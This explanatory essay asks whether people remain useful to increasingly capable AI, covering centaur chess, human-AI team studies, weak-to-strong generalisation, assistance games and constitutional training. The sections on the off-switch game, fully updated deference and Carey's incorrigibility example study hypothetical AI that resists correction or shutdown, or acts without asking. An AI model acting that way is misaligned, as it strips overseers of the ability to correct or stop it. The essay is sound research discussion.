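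Developers can therefore generate large amounts of useful training text wherever they can check it, and can probably use some unchecked text as long as they keep the original human text. Generated text helps models learn general skills such as algebra and programming, but it can't supply facts missing from both the original data and the checker. For example, a model could write at length about labelling machines without mentioning that one plant's sensor has read five degrees high since March.

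## Whether people still add anything once the machine is better

Suppose the controller at the bottling plant has practised until it chooses heater settings better than the engineer does. The plant could still ask for her opinion before each change, which is worth doing if it improves that decision. It could also keep using her corrections to train the controller, which is worth doing if the controller then decides better without her. Her corrections can be useful for training even if her advice no longer improves decisions, but writers often use evidence about decisions that people and machines make together to argue about whether people can still teach the machine.

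### What a weaker adviser is worth

An adviser who is less accurate than the machine can still improve a decision if her errors differ from the machine's. Say that both of them estimate the best heater temperature, and that neither leans towards guessing too high or too low. Call the typical size of the machine's errors $m$ and of the human's $h$ (strictly, these are standard deviations). Let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If the plant averages the two estimates and gives the human's a weight of $w$, the average squared error, or variance, is

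$$(1-w)^2m^2+w^2h^2+2w(1-w)\rho mh.$$

The best weight, which makes this as small as possible, is

$$w=\frac{m^2-\rho mh}{m^2+h^2-2\rho mh}.$$

If a machine is typically off by 1 degree, an engineer is typically off by 3, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight for her estimate is 1/10. This lowers the variance by 10%, from 1 to $0.9^2\times1+0.1^2\times9=0.90$. If their errors have a correlation of 1/3, the numerator of the best weight is $1-1=0$, so her estimate adds nothing, although she is as accurate as before. In general, the engineer stops helping when the correlation $\rho$ reaches $m/h$, the ratio of the machine's typical error to hers. Above that, the best weight is negative, so the plant should move slightly away from her recommendation, but it would have to know the correlation very well to try this.

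As the machine improves, the adviser's contribution shrinks quickly. If the machine's typical error fell to 0.3 degrees and hers stayed at 3, the best weight for her estimate would be about 1%, and a correlation of 0.1 between their errors would be enough to reduce that weight to zero.

The plant also has to apply the right weight, and people tend to give their own opinions more than a tenth. If the plant averages the controller's and the engineer's estimates equally, and their errors are unrelated, the variance is $0.25\times1+0.25\times9=2.5$, two and a half times that of the controller alone. With these numbers, giving the engineer's estimate any weight above 0.2 makes the result less accurate than using the controller alone.

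Many decisions are yes or no, so the two answers can't be averaged, and the person must either accept the machine's answer or override it. Suppose the machine is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the person in 70, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in about 34 cases, and the machine will be right in 27 of those. If the person overrides the machine in every disagreement, the pair gets 70 cases right. If the person overrides it in a random half of them, the pair gets 80. The pair does better than 90 only if more than half of the overrides are correct, so the person has to be able to recognise the 7 disagreements where the machine is wrong.

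All this assumes that neither estimate is consistently too high or too low. If a heater's sensor has read five degrees high since a repair in March, a controller trained before then will set the heater five degrees too cold every time. An engineer who mentions the repair removes the whole error, even if she is bad at guessing temperatures. A person with local context can therefore remain valuable long after her general judgement has stopped helping.

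Other machines can also make different errors. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book about the dangers of advanced AI. Its companion page *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* argues that a superintelligence could get more varied advice from a range of AI minds than from people. The formula supports part of this. A second machine as accurate as the first cuts the variance by 10% even if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, which is the same reduction the engineer provides with errors unrelated to the first machine's. But if her errors are unrelated to those of both machines, adding her would cut the remaining variance by another 9%, so the second machine doesn't by itself make her redundant, although it might cost less.

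### Human and engine teams in chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that could beat them. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov then proposed letting each player consult a chess engine during the game. He played the first such match in June 1998 in León, Spain, and drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov. Later freestyle chess tournaments allowed any kind of help, including several computers and several people. Players call a team of people and engines a centaur.

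In the first big freestyle tournament, in 2005, teams of people and computers did much better than engines alone. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that both entries from the chess supercomputer Hydra went out in the main section. With four entrants left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the most powerful chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer. Four days later, two amateurs from New Hampshire won under the name ZackS. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gave their ratings as 1685 and 1398, and some of the grandmasters in the event were rated about 1,000 points higher. Without computers, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in 300 games. The amateurs evidently knew how to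 use their three computers and four engines, but they can't have added much chess knowledge.

Two years later the advantage was already hard to see. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) describes the main stage of the sixth event in the series, which had 112 entrants. The engine Rybka, playing by itself on 32 processors, came first. About half the entrants let their engines play automatically, and so did five of the ten who qualified for the final, as one would expect if the people made no difference. An entry named ZackS finished 54th. A centaur won the final, but it belonged to Vasik Rajlich, who had written Rybka.

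The best direct comparison comes from a 2014 chess tournament with 30 entrants and a $20,000 prize fund. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, counted 96 games between centaurs (people playing with the help of engines) and unaided engines in the first 18 rounds. The centaurs won 24, drew 59 and lost 13, scoring 53.5 to 42.5. They played White, which moves first, in 54 of those games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so they would have scored about 54% if they had played each colour equally often. That margin is only one and a half times its standard error, so it could be luck. The centaurs only broke even in the 30 games against a private engine that ran on unusually powerful computers. A centaur nevertheless won the tournament, with 20.5 points from 29 games according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). In a similar event in 2017,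 an engine reportedly came first and the best centaur third.

Evidence from the quality of moves is mixed for the earlier period. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a 2013 version of Stockfish to evaluate about 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008, and as many by engines playing alone in the same years. Of the 100 performances that matched Stockfish's choice of move most often, 85 were freestyle. In a ranking by average size of error, freestyle players had slightly under half of the top places. The eng
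performances with the smallest errors mostly came from test matches with more thinking time, so the comparison is a little unfair to the freestyle players. Stockfish may also have underrated good moves that it could not assess correctly.

People in these teams mostly helped by directing the engines. Nickel mentions deciding how long to think, looking deeper into critical lines, comparing programs that disagreed, and choosing between moves the engines rated equal. Some players also studied their opponents. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how Alcala, who came second in 2014, relied on an automatic entrant's predictability to prepare for it. But people also took longer, made mistakes operating the software, and interrupted analysis that would have found the best move.

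A chess game from 2014 shows how a person could help an engine. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, had a winning check with his queen, but several engines rated it as no better than a draw. He trusted the ratings and exchanged pieces into an equal endgame. In later tests, Stockfish took three minutes to find the check. When someone entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish found the winning idea in about half a minute. A person who suspected that the check was strong only had to have the engine analyze the position after it.

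Centaurs therefore kept some advantage for 10 to 20 years after Deep Blue's match, depending on how much weight one gives to the events of 2007 and 2014. The writer Gwern Branwen expected other fields to go the same way, predicting that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years before the person became a liability, as reported in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018). A commenter objected that one can't generalise from games with limited options and full information to everything people do. Branwen replied that, in that case, Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen should not have used centaurs to reassure people about other kinds of work.

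In chess, the person and the engine both see the whole board, so the person has no information about the position that the engine lacks. That makes chess about the worst case for human advisers. People may stay useful for longer in other fields, where they may know things the system doesn't, such as that a machine was repaired in March. For the same reason, the early success of centaurs (teams of a person and a chess engine) was never good evidence about hospitals or factories.

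### From handwritten rules to lessons for grandmasters

Engines also stopped using the chess knowledge that people had written into them. Until 2020, Stockfish judged positions with a formula "handcrafted by experts", according to its *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. That August, its developers added a small neural network that could do the same job, trained on evaluations of millions of positions, each searched to a moderate depth. Stockfish 12 typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the previous version, according to its release announcement.

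The developers kept the old formula alongside the network for three years. They deleted it from the code in August 2023, and the first release without it was Stockfish 16.1, in 2024. By then the formula was about 250 rating points weaker than the network, which corresponds to scoring 19% against it.

Human knowledge probably helped to train the network that replaced it. The engines that produced the first training evaluations presumably still used the handcrafted formula, but they searched many moves ahead before scoring a position. The network learned to produce similar scores without searching, and the engine could then use those scores in its own search ahead. So the experts' rules could help to train a network even if they later became a hindrance in play.

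The neural network that replaced Stockfish's old evaluation formula is stronger, but players can't learn from it in the same way. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one chess programmer complained about the removal, saying the formula had a dozen or so factors that matched the way people think and that users could switch on and off.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to get such lessons out of AlphaZero, which had learned chess by self-play. They searched the numbers its network computes internally for concepts, meaning patterns connected with a planned series of moves. They first kept only the teachable concepts, which another AI program could learn and use to choose moves. Each concept also had to be new, containing information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.

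Researchers picked chess positions that illustrated concepts AlphaZero had learned and gave them to four leading grandmasters. In one position, most players would continue their attack by capturing a pawn with a rook, but AlphaZero retreated its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. After studying AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters found moves of this kind more often than before. The sample was very small, and some of the gain may have come from practice with such puzzles, but the result suggests that people can learn at least part of what a stronger machine has learned.

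Learning from a machine can make someone a better player but leave her with less to add to the machine's judgment. Suppose it reduces her typical error from 3 to 2, but she now makes some of the same mistakes as the machine, which raises the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.5. By the formula above, the best weight to give her judgment falls from a tenth to zero.

### Experiments with human and AI teams

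Outside chess, researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 of them, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people and AI together scored about 0.23 standard deviations lower (measured by Hedges' $g$) than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination did better than the people alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Since AI keeps improving, tasks will probably move from the first group to the second.

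The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and read the studies, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers:

| Comparison | Older AI (2024 analysis) | Generative AI (2026 analysis) |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

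If scores follow a bell curve, +0.53 means a randomly chosen person with AI beats a randomly chosen person without it about 65% of the time. With −0.35, the combination beats the better of the person or the AI working alone about 40% of the time. An employer who compares assisted staff with unassisted staff will see an improvement, and may never find out that the AI would have done better alone. The gap does not clearly show that things have got worse since the earlier studies, because the margins of error overlap.

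Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI by itself, so the second row depends on a small part of the evidence. The comparison is also somewhat biased against the teams, because it compares each team with whichever scored higher, the person or the AI. If the two are equally good, one will usually score higher by luck, and a manager who has to choose in advance can't know which. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the automated work. The results also varied enormously between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any one job.

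Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This may be because a person doing her own part has fewer chances to replace the AI's correct answer with a wrong one. But the studies did not randomly assign this arrangement, and those that used it may have differed in other ways.

Two randomised trials by Goh and colleagues tested doctors with GPT-4. In the first (*JAMA Network Open*, 2024), 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with only the usual reference sources, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In the second (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), 92 doctors made decisions about treatment and further care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. The companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims that doctors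 with AI often do worse than AI alone, which fits the first trial but not the second.

Neither trial provides evidence that the doctors improved on GPT-4. But a written case, like most benchmark tasks, supplies the facts that a doctor on a ward would have to find. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

All of these experiments measure how well people and machines do a task together. They don't test whether the people's corrections would have improved the AI for the next task.

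### Weaker teachers, stronger students

Research on weak-to-strong generalisation asks what happens when a teacher is less capable than the learner. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI with a small language model in place of the human teacher. They first trained the small model on a task with correct answers. It then labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and a much larger model trained on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher. The share of the gap that the weak teacher's labels recover is

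$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct answers}-\text{teacher's score}}.$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy with correct answers 90%, the share is $15/30$, or half. A student that only imitates its teacher has a share of 0.

A student can outperform its teacher for two reasons. First, random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples. If a teacher is right 70% of the time and errs at random, there is about a 98% chance that most of her answers to 25 similar questions will be right. An adviser on a single decision gives only one answer, so there are no other answers to offset a mistake. The second reason, which Burns and colleagues emphasise, is that the large model being taught has already learned much of what it needs in earlier training, so the labels only have to indicate which task it should do.

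The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Share recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, up to 40% or more when the two were close in size | Passing the lesson through models of intermediate size |
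| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and hardly ever over 20% | Extra training without labels |

On the language questions, rewarding the student for confidence raised the share from about 25% to nearly 80% when the weakest teacher was paired with the largest student. The reward let the student disagree with labels that were probably wrong.

Without that help, students copied some of their teachers' mistakes, agreeing with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. When a student was much larger than its teacher, it often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the teacher's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by 15 percentage points on the language questions, but Burns and colleagues needed the correct answers to find that moment, and people teaching a machine better than themselves will not have them.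 Encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the mistakes.

A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also finds that too much training on weak labels does harm. In its analysis, the student's results depend on how accurate the teacher is and on whether the teacher's confidence matches how often it is right. For problems with numerical answers, the paper proves that under certain assumptions the student beats its teacher by at least the amount they disagree.

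These experiments may overstate how easily people will be able to teach stronger models. The large models were trained on a great deal of human writing, which contains good answers to questions like those in the tests. Nobody has written down answers beyond human ability, so a few labels might not be enough to elicit them. Future models will also have learned a lot about how people think, which could make human mistakes easier for them to imitate than a small model's mistakes.

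A few correct examples can be more useful than many doubtful ones. For the largest models, Burns and colleagues found that five correct examples in the input often worked about as well as training on a full set of correct answers. So when a model already understands a task, an expert may only need to give it a handful of careful examples, and that teaching may stay useful long after more examples stop being necessary.

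Weak teachers had the most trouble passing on preferences. Burns and colleagues suspect that a weak teacher succeeds when the large model already has a clear internal idea of the task. A model may have a clear idea of chess or grammar from what it has read, but a much vaguer idea of which answer a particular group of people would choose.

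## Whether a machine can finish learning what people want

The jam counter can show whether the engineer or the controller is right about a heater setting, but no instrument can show whether the plant manager would rather ship crooked labels than stop the line, because that depends on her preferences. This suggests an argument that people will stay indispensable. However capable a machine becomes, its job is to serve people's wishes, and those wishes come from people.

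But a machine doesn't have to ask people what they want every time. A secretary who has worked for the same person for twenty years can answer most of that person's letters without asking. The argument holds only if a machine could never learn people's wishes well enough to stop asking, or if it should ask even when it can correctly predict the answer.

### Teaching a goal in a game for two

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from what someone does to what she wants. In its ordinary form, the machine watches her as if she were alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, saw two flaws in this. A robot that simply adopted the wishes it inferred would want coffee for itself every morning. And someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never shows where the spare beans are. They therefore turned the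 problem into a game for two players:

1. Chance picks a starting situation and a value of $\theta$, which describes what the person wants. She knows $\theta$. The robot knows only how likely each value is.
2. Both players see the situation, and each chooses an action.
3. Both get the same reward, which depends on $\theta$.
4. Each sees what the other did, and the robot revises its estimate of $\theta$. The situation changes and they play again.

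In one example, a person wants paperclips and staples, and each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and each staple $1-\theta$. She first makes two items of her choice while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.49, she very slightly prefers staples, and making two of them gives her the most immediate value, 1.02. A robot that expects her to make whatever she values most learns from this only that $\theta$ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1.00, but a robot that takes this as a sign that she values both about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

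So the theory gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although nobody programmed either aim separately. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later presented a faster way to solve such games, which also works when the person isn't perfectly rational. The person taught deliberately in the paper's larger games, too.

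In the office-supplies example, though, the person teaches for one turn, and then the robot works alone. So although the theory makes people essential as teachers, it doesn't imply that they will remain so.

### What an answer is worth

A companion paper calculated how much a machine gains by letting someone overrule it. In the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed, a robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person. It doesn't know $U$, which may be negative, but she does. The robot moves first and has three options:

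- It can act at once, bypassing her, which gives her $U$.
- It can switch itself off, which gives her 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. She then lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Without asking, the best the robot can do on average is the larger of $E[U]$ and 0, where $E$ means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. If it asks, she allows the action only when $U$ is positive, so the average result is $E[\max(U,0)]$. Asking is therefore worth

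$$E[\max(U,0)]-\max(E[U],0).$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. A robot that is trying to help her therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even if it is fairly confident in its plan.

Suppose the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$E[\max(U,0)]=\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)+\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

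where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the area under it to the left of a point. With a mean and standard deviation of 1, this is $0.841+0.242=1.083$. Acting at once gives 1 on average, so asking is worth 0.083. As the robot learns more and its uncertainty falls, that value shrinks very quickly:

| Standard deviation (mean 1) | Chance that the action does harm | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
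| 2 | 31% | 0.396 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 |

Halving the standard deviation of the robot's uncertainty from 1 to 0.5 removes about 95% of the benefit of asking. If each question took time worth 0.01 to the person, the robot would ask at a standard deviation of 1 and stop well before it reached 0.5.

People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. Suppose a machine sees a 90% chance that an action is worth 10 to someone and a 10% chance that it is worth minus 10. Acting at once gives 8 on average, and asking her first gives 9 if she never errs. If she gives the wrong answer one time in ten, asking also gives 8. The better the machine knows what she wants, the more reliable her judgement has to be for asking to help. If it is 99% sure,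 she has to be wrong less than one time in a hundred.

A designer can't avoid this by making the machine less sure than the evidence warrants. In the researchers' calculations, the machine did the most good when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it easier to correct but less useful, and the loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions it had to choose from.

The value of $U$ depends on facts as well as wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a machine could have learned exactly what someone wants and still choose something disastrous because it lacks a fact that she knows. It can therefore still be useful for the machine to ask her about local context, such as a newly replaced sensor, after it has learned her wishes.

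### Nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that uncertainty about what people want can't make a machine accept correction for long. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the machine has learned everything it expects to learn from people, its uncertainty gives it no further reason to defer to them. If it can foresee that point, it may have a reason to resist correction earlier.

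Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument with a machine that has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and when its programmer reaches for the off switch, it concludes that blue was wrong. If it guesses between the other two, it has a 50% chance of being right. If people left to themselves would achieve, say, 60% of what the machine could achieve with the right theory, letting them switch it off is better than guessing. But it could also prevent the shutdown, find out which of the two theories is right and then achieve 100%. The machine would judge this the best choice, but it would be terrible if people wanted none of the three.

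Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged part of the difficulty. In their game, the person's decision about the switch is the machine's only source of information about $U$. They wrote that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

In the same exchange, Stuart Russell, a co-author of both papers on these games, replied to Yudkowsky that a machine that starts with a wide range of theories of what people want would keep narrowing them down, while acting cautiously and asking permission. He argued that it would also have to ask whether to stay switched on to observe, because people might object to that too, for instance if the machine is blocking a railway line. It could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had given every better theory a probability of zero. If the true theory were missing but one that delivered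 99.9% of the value were included, he thought people would probably still be far better off than without the machine.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops asking when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He also thinks that every learning rule anyone can currently write down would settle on something far from what people value. A machine with a slightly wrong rule would need correction, unlike one with a perfect rule, but would not let anyone fix it.

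The formula supports Yudkowsky's narrower point that the value of asking goes to zero as the machine learns. A machine that had really learned what people want could stop asking without doing harm, but stopping could be dangerous if none of the machine's theories were close enough to the truth. The formula can't be used to tell whether one is. Russell's case is also stronger if the learning is slow enough for people to notice mistakes in the method.

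There is also the practical obstacle that nobody knows how to build this kind of uncertainty reliably into a network trained in the usual way. Russell objected that this is a problem for deep learning rather than for AI in general, and that future systems might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program. But today's language models are deep learning systems, so the theorems describe a possible design more than current products.

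### A mistake in the machine's model of people

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a machine can be impossible to correct even when it has plenty left to learn, using a game in which a programmer may have made a sign error.

In one example, $\theta$ represents what a person wants and is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2-52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if it is 1. In 10% of cases, the programmer mistakenly typed $2+52\theta$. The machine then calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so no advice from the person can change its choice, and if someone tells it to shut down halfway through, it carries on.

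The error and a $\theta$ of 1 occur together in 5% of games, and the person loses 50 each time, which lowers the average result by 2.5. A person can get at most 2 in a game, so people lose on average whatever instructions they give. Carey then added a shutdown command that the machine must obey. The person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine does not take it. She gets 1 in the 90% of games without the error and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average.

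That repair fails if the machine can avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey tried rewarding it for shutting down, but a large reward made it shut down even when nothing was wrong. A reward that only made up for what the machine would lose worked when avoiding the button left it worse off, but failed when avoiding the button left it slightly better off. He concluded that the theorems cannot replace a working shutdown button, ideally a small module whose code engineers can verify separately from everything else.

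He also showed that testing a model of someone against her behaviour can miss a fault. A machine might be unable to distinguish two actions, a better one that the person always chooses and a worse one. Because it has one label for both, it would predict her choice correctly every time but always do the worse one when it took over from her.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a similar danger for systems that modify themselves. A system might discard a concept such as consent because it doesn't help the system earn reward. It would then treat later corrections about consent as noise or isolated exceptions and learn no general lesson from them. As in the previous case, teaching would end while the system still had a great deal to learn. The paper doesn't claim to have validated this in deployed systems.

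### Wishes that keep moving

In all these models, what the machine has to learn is fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define $\theta$ as static and belonging to one person. Real people's wishes change, so the learning may never finish.

The same arithmetic shows roughly how often the machine would need to ask. Suppose it has reduced its uncertainty about the value of an action to a standard deviation of 0.5, where asking is worth 0.004. The manager's valuation then drifts at random, with a standard deviation of 0.25 per month. The variances of independent changes add, so after a year the machine's variance has risen from 0.25 to $0.25+12\times0.0625=1$. If its best guess is still 1, asking is worth 0.083 again. People whose wishes change will therefore always have something to tell a machine, but in this example one conversation a year would be enough. The machine might also learn of many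 changes by watching what the manager does.

Past behaviour may also fail to show what a person would want in a new situation. The manager has always shipped crooked labels in the week of a big order. She might do it because she cares about the customer's deadline or because her bonus depends on volume. Either motive would have led her to do the same thing every time, so a machine can't work out which one she has from her past behaviour. The two motives would lead to different choices the first time a customer says it would rather wait for straight labels. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a version of this for a machine that learns by watching. If an action is best under two goals, a machine that sees it can't be certain which goal is the true one, even if the person never errs. Suppose the machine starts with even odds between the goals. If the action is the only best one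 under the true goal but is tied with one other action under the other goal, the machine ends up two-thirds sure of the true goal. If the action is the only best one under both, the machine learns nothing about which goal is true.

Asking the manager about the new case could settle the matter if the manager has an answer. People often don't have one until someone asks, and then it depends on how the question is worded. Astral Codex Ten points out that people sometimes want a thing under a pleasant name and oppose it under an unpleasant one, or want something but not its consequences. An employee might say yes to "flexible hours" and no to "being on call", though both describe the same rota, so a machine that chose the wording could also choose her answer. A machine could predict both answers perfectly and still not be able to determine what she wants. Somebody has to decide which description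 is fair, or how long she should think before her answer counts.

Knowing what each person wants doesn't settle disagreements between people either. Suppose the production manager prefers shipping crooked labels to slowing the line, and slowing it to stopping it. The quality manager prefers slowing to stopping, and stopping to shipping. The head of maintenance prefers stopping to shipping, and shipping to slowing, because the nozzles clog at low speed. Two of the three prefer shipping to slowing, two prefer slowing to stopping, and two prefer stopping to shipping. Each option loses a vote against one of the others, so even a machine that knew all three rankings could not tell from them what the group wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such competing objectives to future work.

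Because people's wishes change and new situations arise, a machine will keep needing evidence about what people want, though it may need little if it predicts them well. When people disagree or haven't made up their minds, someone still has to choose, however much evidence the machine has about them.

### Written principles instead of ratings

In practice, developers have found that a model can learn a good deal about what people want from a few written instructions. Preference comparisons had required people to judge tens of thousands of answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human judgements of harmfulness with a list of principles that a model applied. They worked at the developer Anthropic, and their method has five steps:

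1. An assistant that people have trained only to be helpful answers a request meant to provoke harm, such as how to break into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The assistant receives instructions to criticise its answer according to a principle, and then to rewrite it. It does this four times, each time with a principle drawn at random from 16.
3. The developers train a base model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
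4. The resulting model writes two answers to each request, and another model picks the less harmful one according to a random principle.
5. These choices train a network that scores answers, and reinforcement learning raises the model's scores, just as it would with human comparisons.

The scoring network learned from 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness made by a model and 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness made by people. When paid workers compared the finished assistants, they judged the new one less harmful than those trained on people's ratings of harm. This result somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the workers had instructions to prefer answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones, whereas the older human ratings had probably rewarded evasion.

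The principles could be short because they only had to point to something the model had already learned, as labels from a weak teacher do. One principle was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

People still wrote the principles, 42,496 of the harmful requests and all the worked examples of criticism, and they made more than 18,000 comparisons to test the results. They also noticed that with too much training, the assistant became preachy and told people who had asked about something offensive that they were valued and cared for. The researchers reworded some principles to discourage this.

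Anthropic now relies on a much longer document, the constitution for its Claude models that it published in January 2026. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, measured it at over 35,000 tokens. The company had decided that a model needs to understand the reasons for a principle to apply it to unfamiliar cases. According to Anthropic's announcement, Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and later models learn from both. People write and revise the constitution with advice from outside experts, though several Claude models are also listed as authors. The announcement gives no figure for how many human ratings the company still collects.

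People's role in teaching AI systems values has partly shifted from judging answers to deciding what standard the answers should meet. That takes fewer people, and it matters more who they are.

### Being asked as evidence and being asked by right

Suppose a polling company could predict every election exactly. Nobody would learn anything new from counting the votes, but few voters would agree to cancel the election. They are entitled to decide, even if someone already knows what they will decide. Similarly, a surgeon who is sure that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask her. If people have a right to a say in what machines do, they would keep that right even if machines could predict perfectly what they would say.

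The off-switch formula does not include such a right, because an answer matters in it only as evidence of what a person wants, and the value of that evidence falls to zero as the machine learns. A machine that had learned that people like to be asked would still skip the question whenever the benefit of acting at once outweighed their annoyance, whereas a patient's right to refuse surgery doesn't depend on how annoyed she would be if no one asked her.

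*Claude's Constitution*, from Anthropic (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), gives both kinds of reason for deferring to people. It tells Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions within her own life. If she wants a bug fixed in a way Claude considers wrong, Claude may voice its concerns but should try to fix it her way. The reason here is her authority, since Claude may well be right about the bug.

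Anthropic's case for human oversight rests mostly on evidence. Training is imperfect, a model might have harmful values without knowing it, and people need to be able to find and correct them. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate oversight "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning", and limits this priority to the current period of AI development. In principle, this avoids Yudkowsky's problem, because the deference doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty. But it does depend on successful training, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match its written guidance. A flaw in training could remove both the deference and what it was supposed to protect.

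A right to a say also raises the question of who gets one. Bai and colleagues called their 16 principles fairly ad hoc and thought a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them. Anthropic consulted experts on the 2026 document, a much narrower group than everyone it affects. In an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany argues that if the company thought its text was inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a version people could follow.

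People are better protected when a machine needs their answers than when they only have a right to be asked. A machine that can't do its job without the manager's answer has to ask her, but once it can predict her answer, it will ask only if its designers or the law make it. Askell and colleagues describe the same loss on a larger scale in Claude's constitution. People who tried to seize power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and could be stopped if enough of them refused. If AI can do that work, those refusals no longer matter, so the constitution asks Claude to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

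## Teaching machines to judge research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, including how to correct a system that has learned the wrong goal. The field is small, and its researchers expect machines to take over much of the work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith, one of the writers of Claude's constitution, argues that there may be a huge amount of this work and very little time to do it. AI may soon speed up the research that makes AI more capable. If safety research still depends on scarce, slow human labour at that point, it will probably fall behind.

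Some practitioners therefore want to pass on their research judgement before that happens. Research judgement is the ability to tell which questions, methods and results are worth pursuing or believing.

### Recording how researchers work

A 2023 proposal was that alignment researchers start recording their work so that developers could later train models on it. Years of thought can go into a ten-page paper, but the paper shows only the result. Edit histories, screen recordings, messages and recorded meetings would also show which ideas a researcher dropped and in what order she tried things. A model could learn from an edit history to predict the next change to a half-finished draft. Researchers could also talk through their reasoning as they worked. One who had tried this estimated that it makes work take 10 to 20% longer.

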